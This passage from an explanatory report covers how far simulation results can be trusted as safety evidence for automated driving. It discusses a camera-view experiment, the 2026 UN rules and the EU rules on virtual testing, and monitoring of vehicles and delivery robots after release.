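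Such arguments can fail in unexpected ways. In another experiment with three policies, Zhang, Jin and colleagues compared runs with the original camera view, runs with a different view from the start, and runs in which the view changed halfway. In 84 cases, the policy succeeded when either view was used throughout but failed when the view changed halfway. A reviewer who had seen both successes could easily have concluded that changing the view was harmless. A sensible precaution is to write down what the argument predicts for a few untested conditions, then test those conditions before relying on the argument for the rest.

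### What regulators require of simulation evidence

Regulators of automated driving have largely adopted this approach. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted two sets of common rules, one for each of two international vehicle agreements. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited systems for managing safety throughout a vehicle's life, and must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the January draft of the rules applied the credibility requirement to simulation, test tracks and public roads.

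The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The rules don't set a single performance threshold, so a manufacturer can't satisfy them with a high simulated score alone. It has to explain why the simulator is good enough for the particular claim, and an assessor has to judge that explanation.

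Some details were still under discussion in mid-2026. A June proposal to amend the global version, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. Reviewers could then compare those limitations with the hazards in the safety case. If a manufacturer documented that its traffic simulator didn't model glare, for instance, the simulator's results couldn't support a claim about driving into a low sun. Officials were also drafting guidance on interpreting the rules, including a section on the credibility of simulations.

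Neither set of rules automatically applies everywhere. A United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July gives countries six months to object to the first set, Regulation No. 185, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object. The second set is a global technical regulation, which each country has to bring into its own law. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), published in January by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, says that a country that decides it can't do this must explain why in writing.

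The European Union has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, most recently amended in March 2026. The original text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), includes criteria for assessing virtual test results. It also requires manufacturers to show that the system is free of unreasonable risk, which it defines as a higher overall risk than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Kalra and Paddock's calculation shows that no manufacturer could use test driving alone to demonstrate, before release, that its system carries no higher risk of death.

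Much of that evidence can come only from vehicles in use, so monitoring after release is very important. These rules are for road vehicles, but the same is true of delivery robots. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each meet 30 red lights a day would pass 300,000 in ten days, enough to test the claim in the example. But if the claim is false, the company will find out when robots drive onto real crossings against a red light, so it should decide before release how it will detect this and when it will stop the robots.
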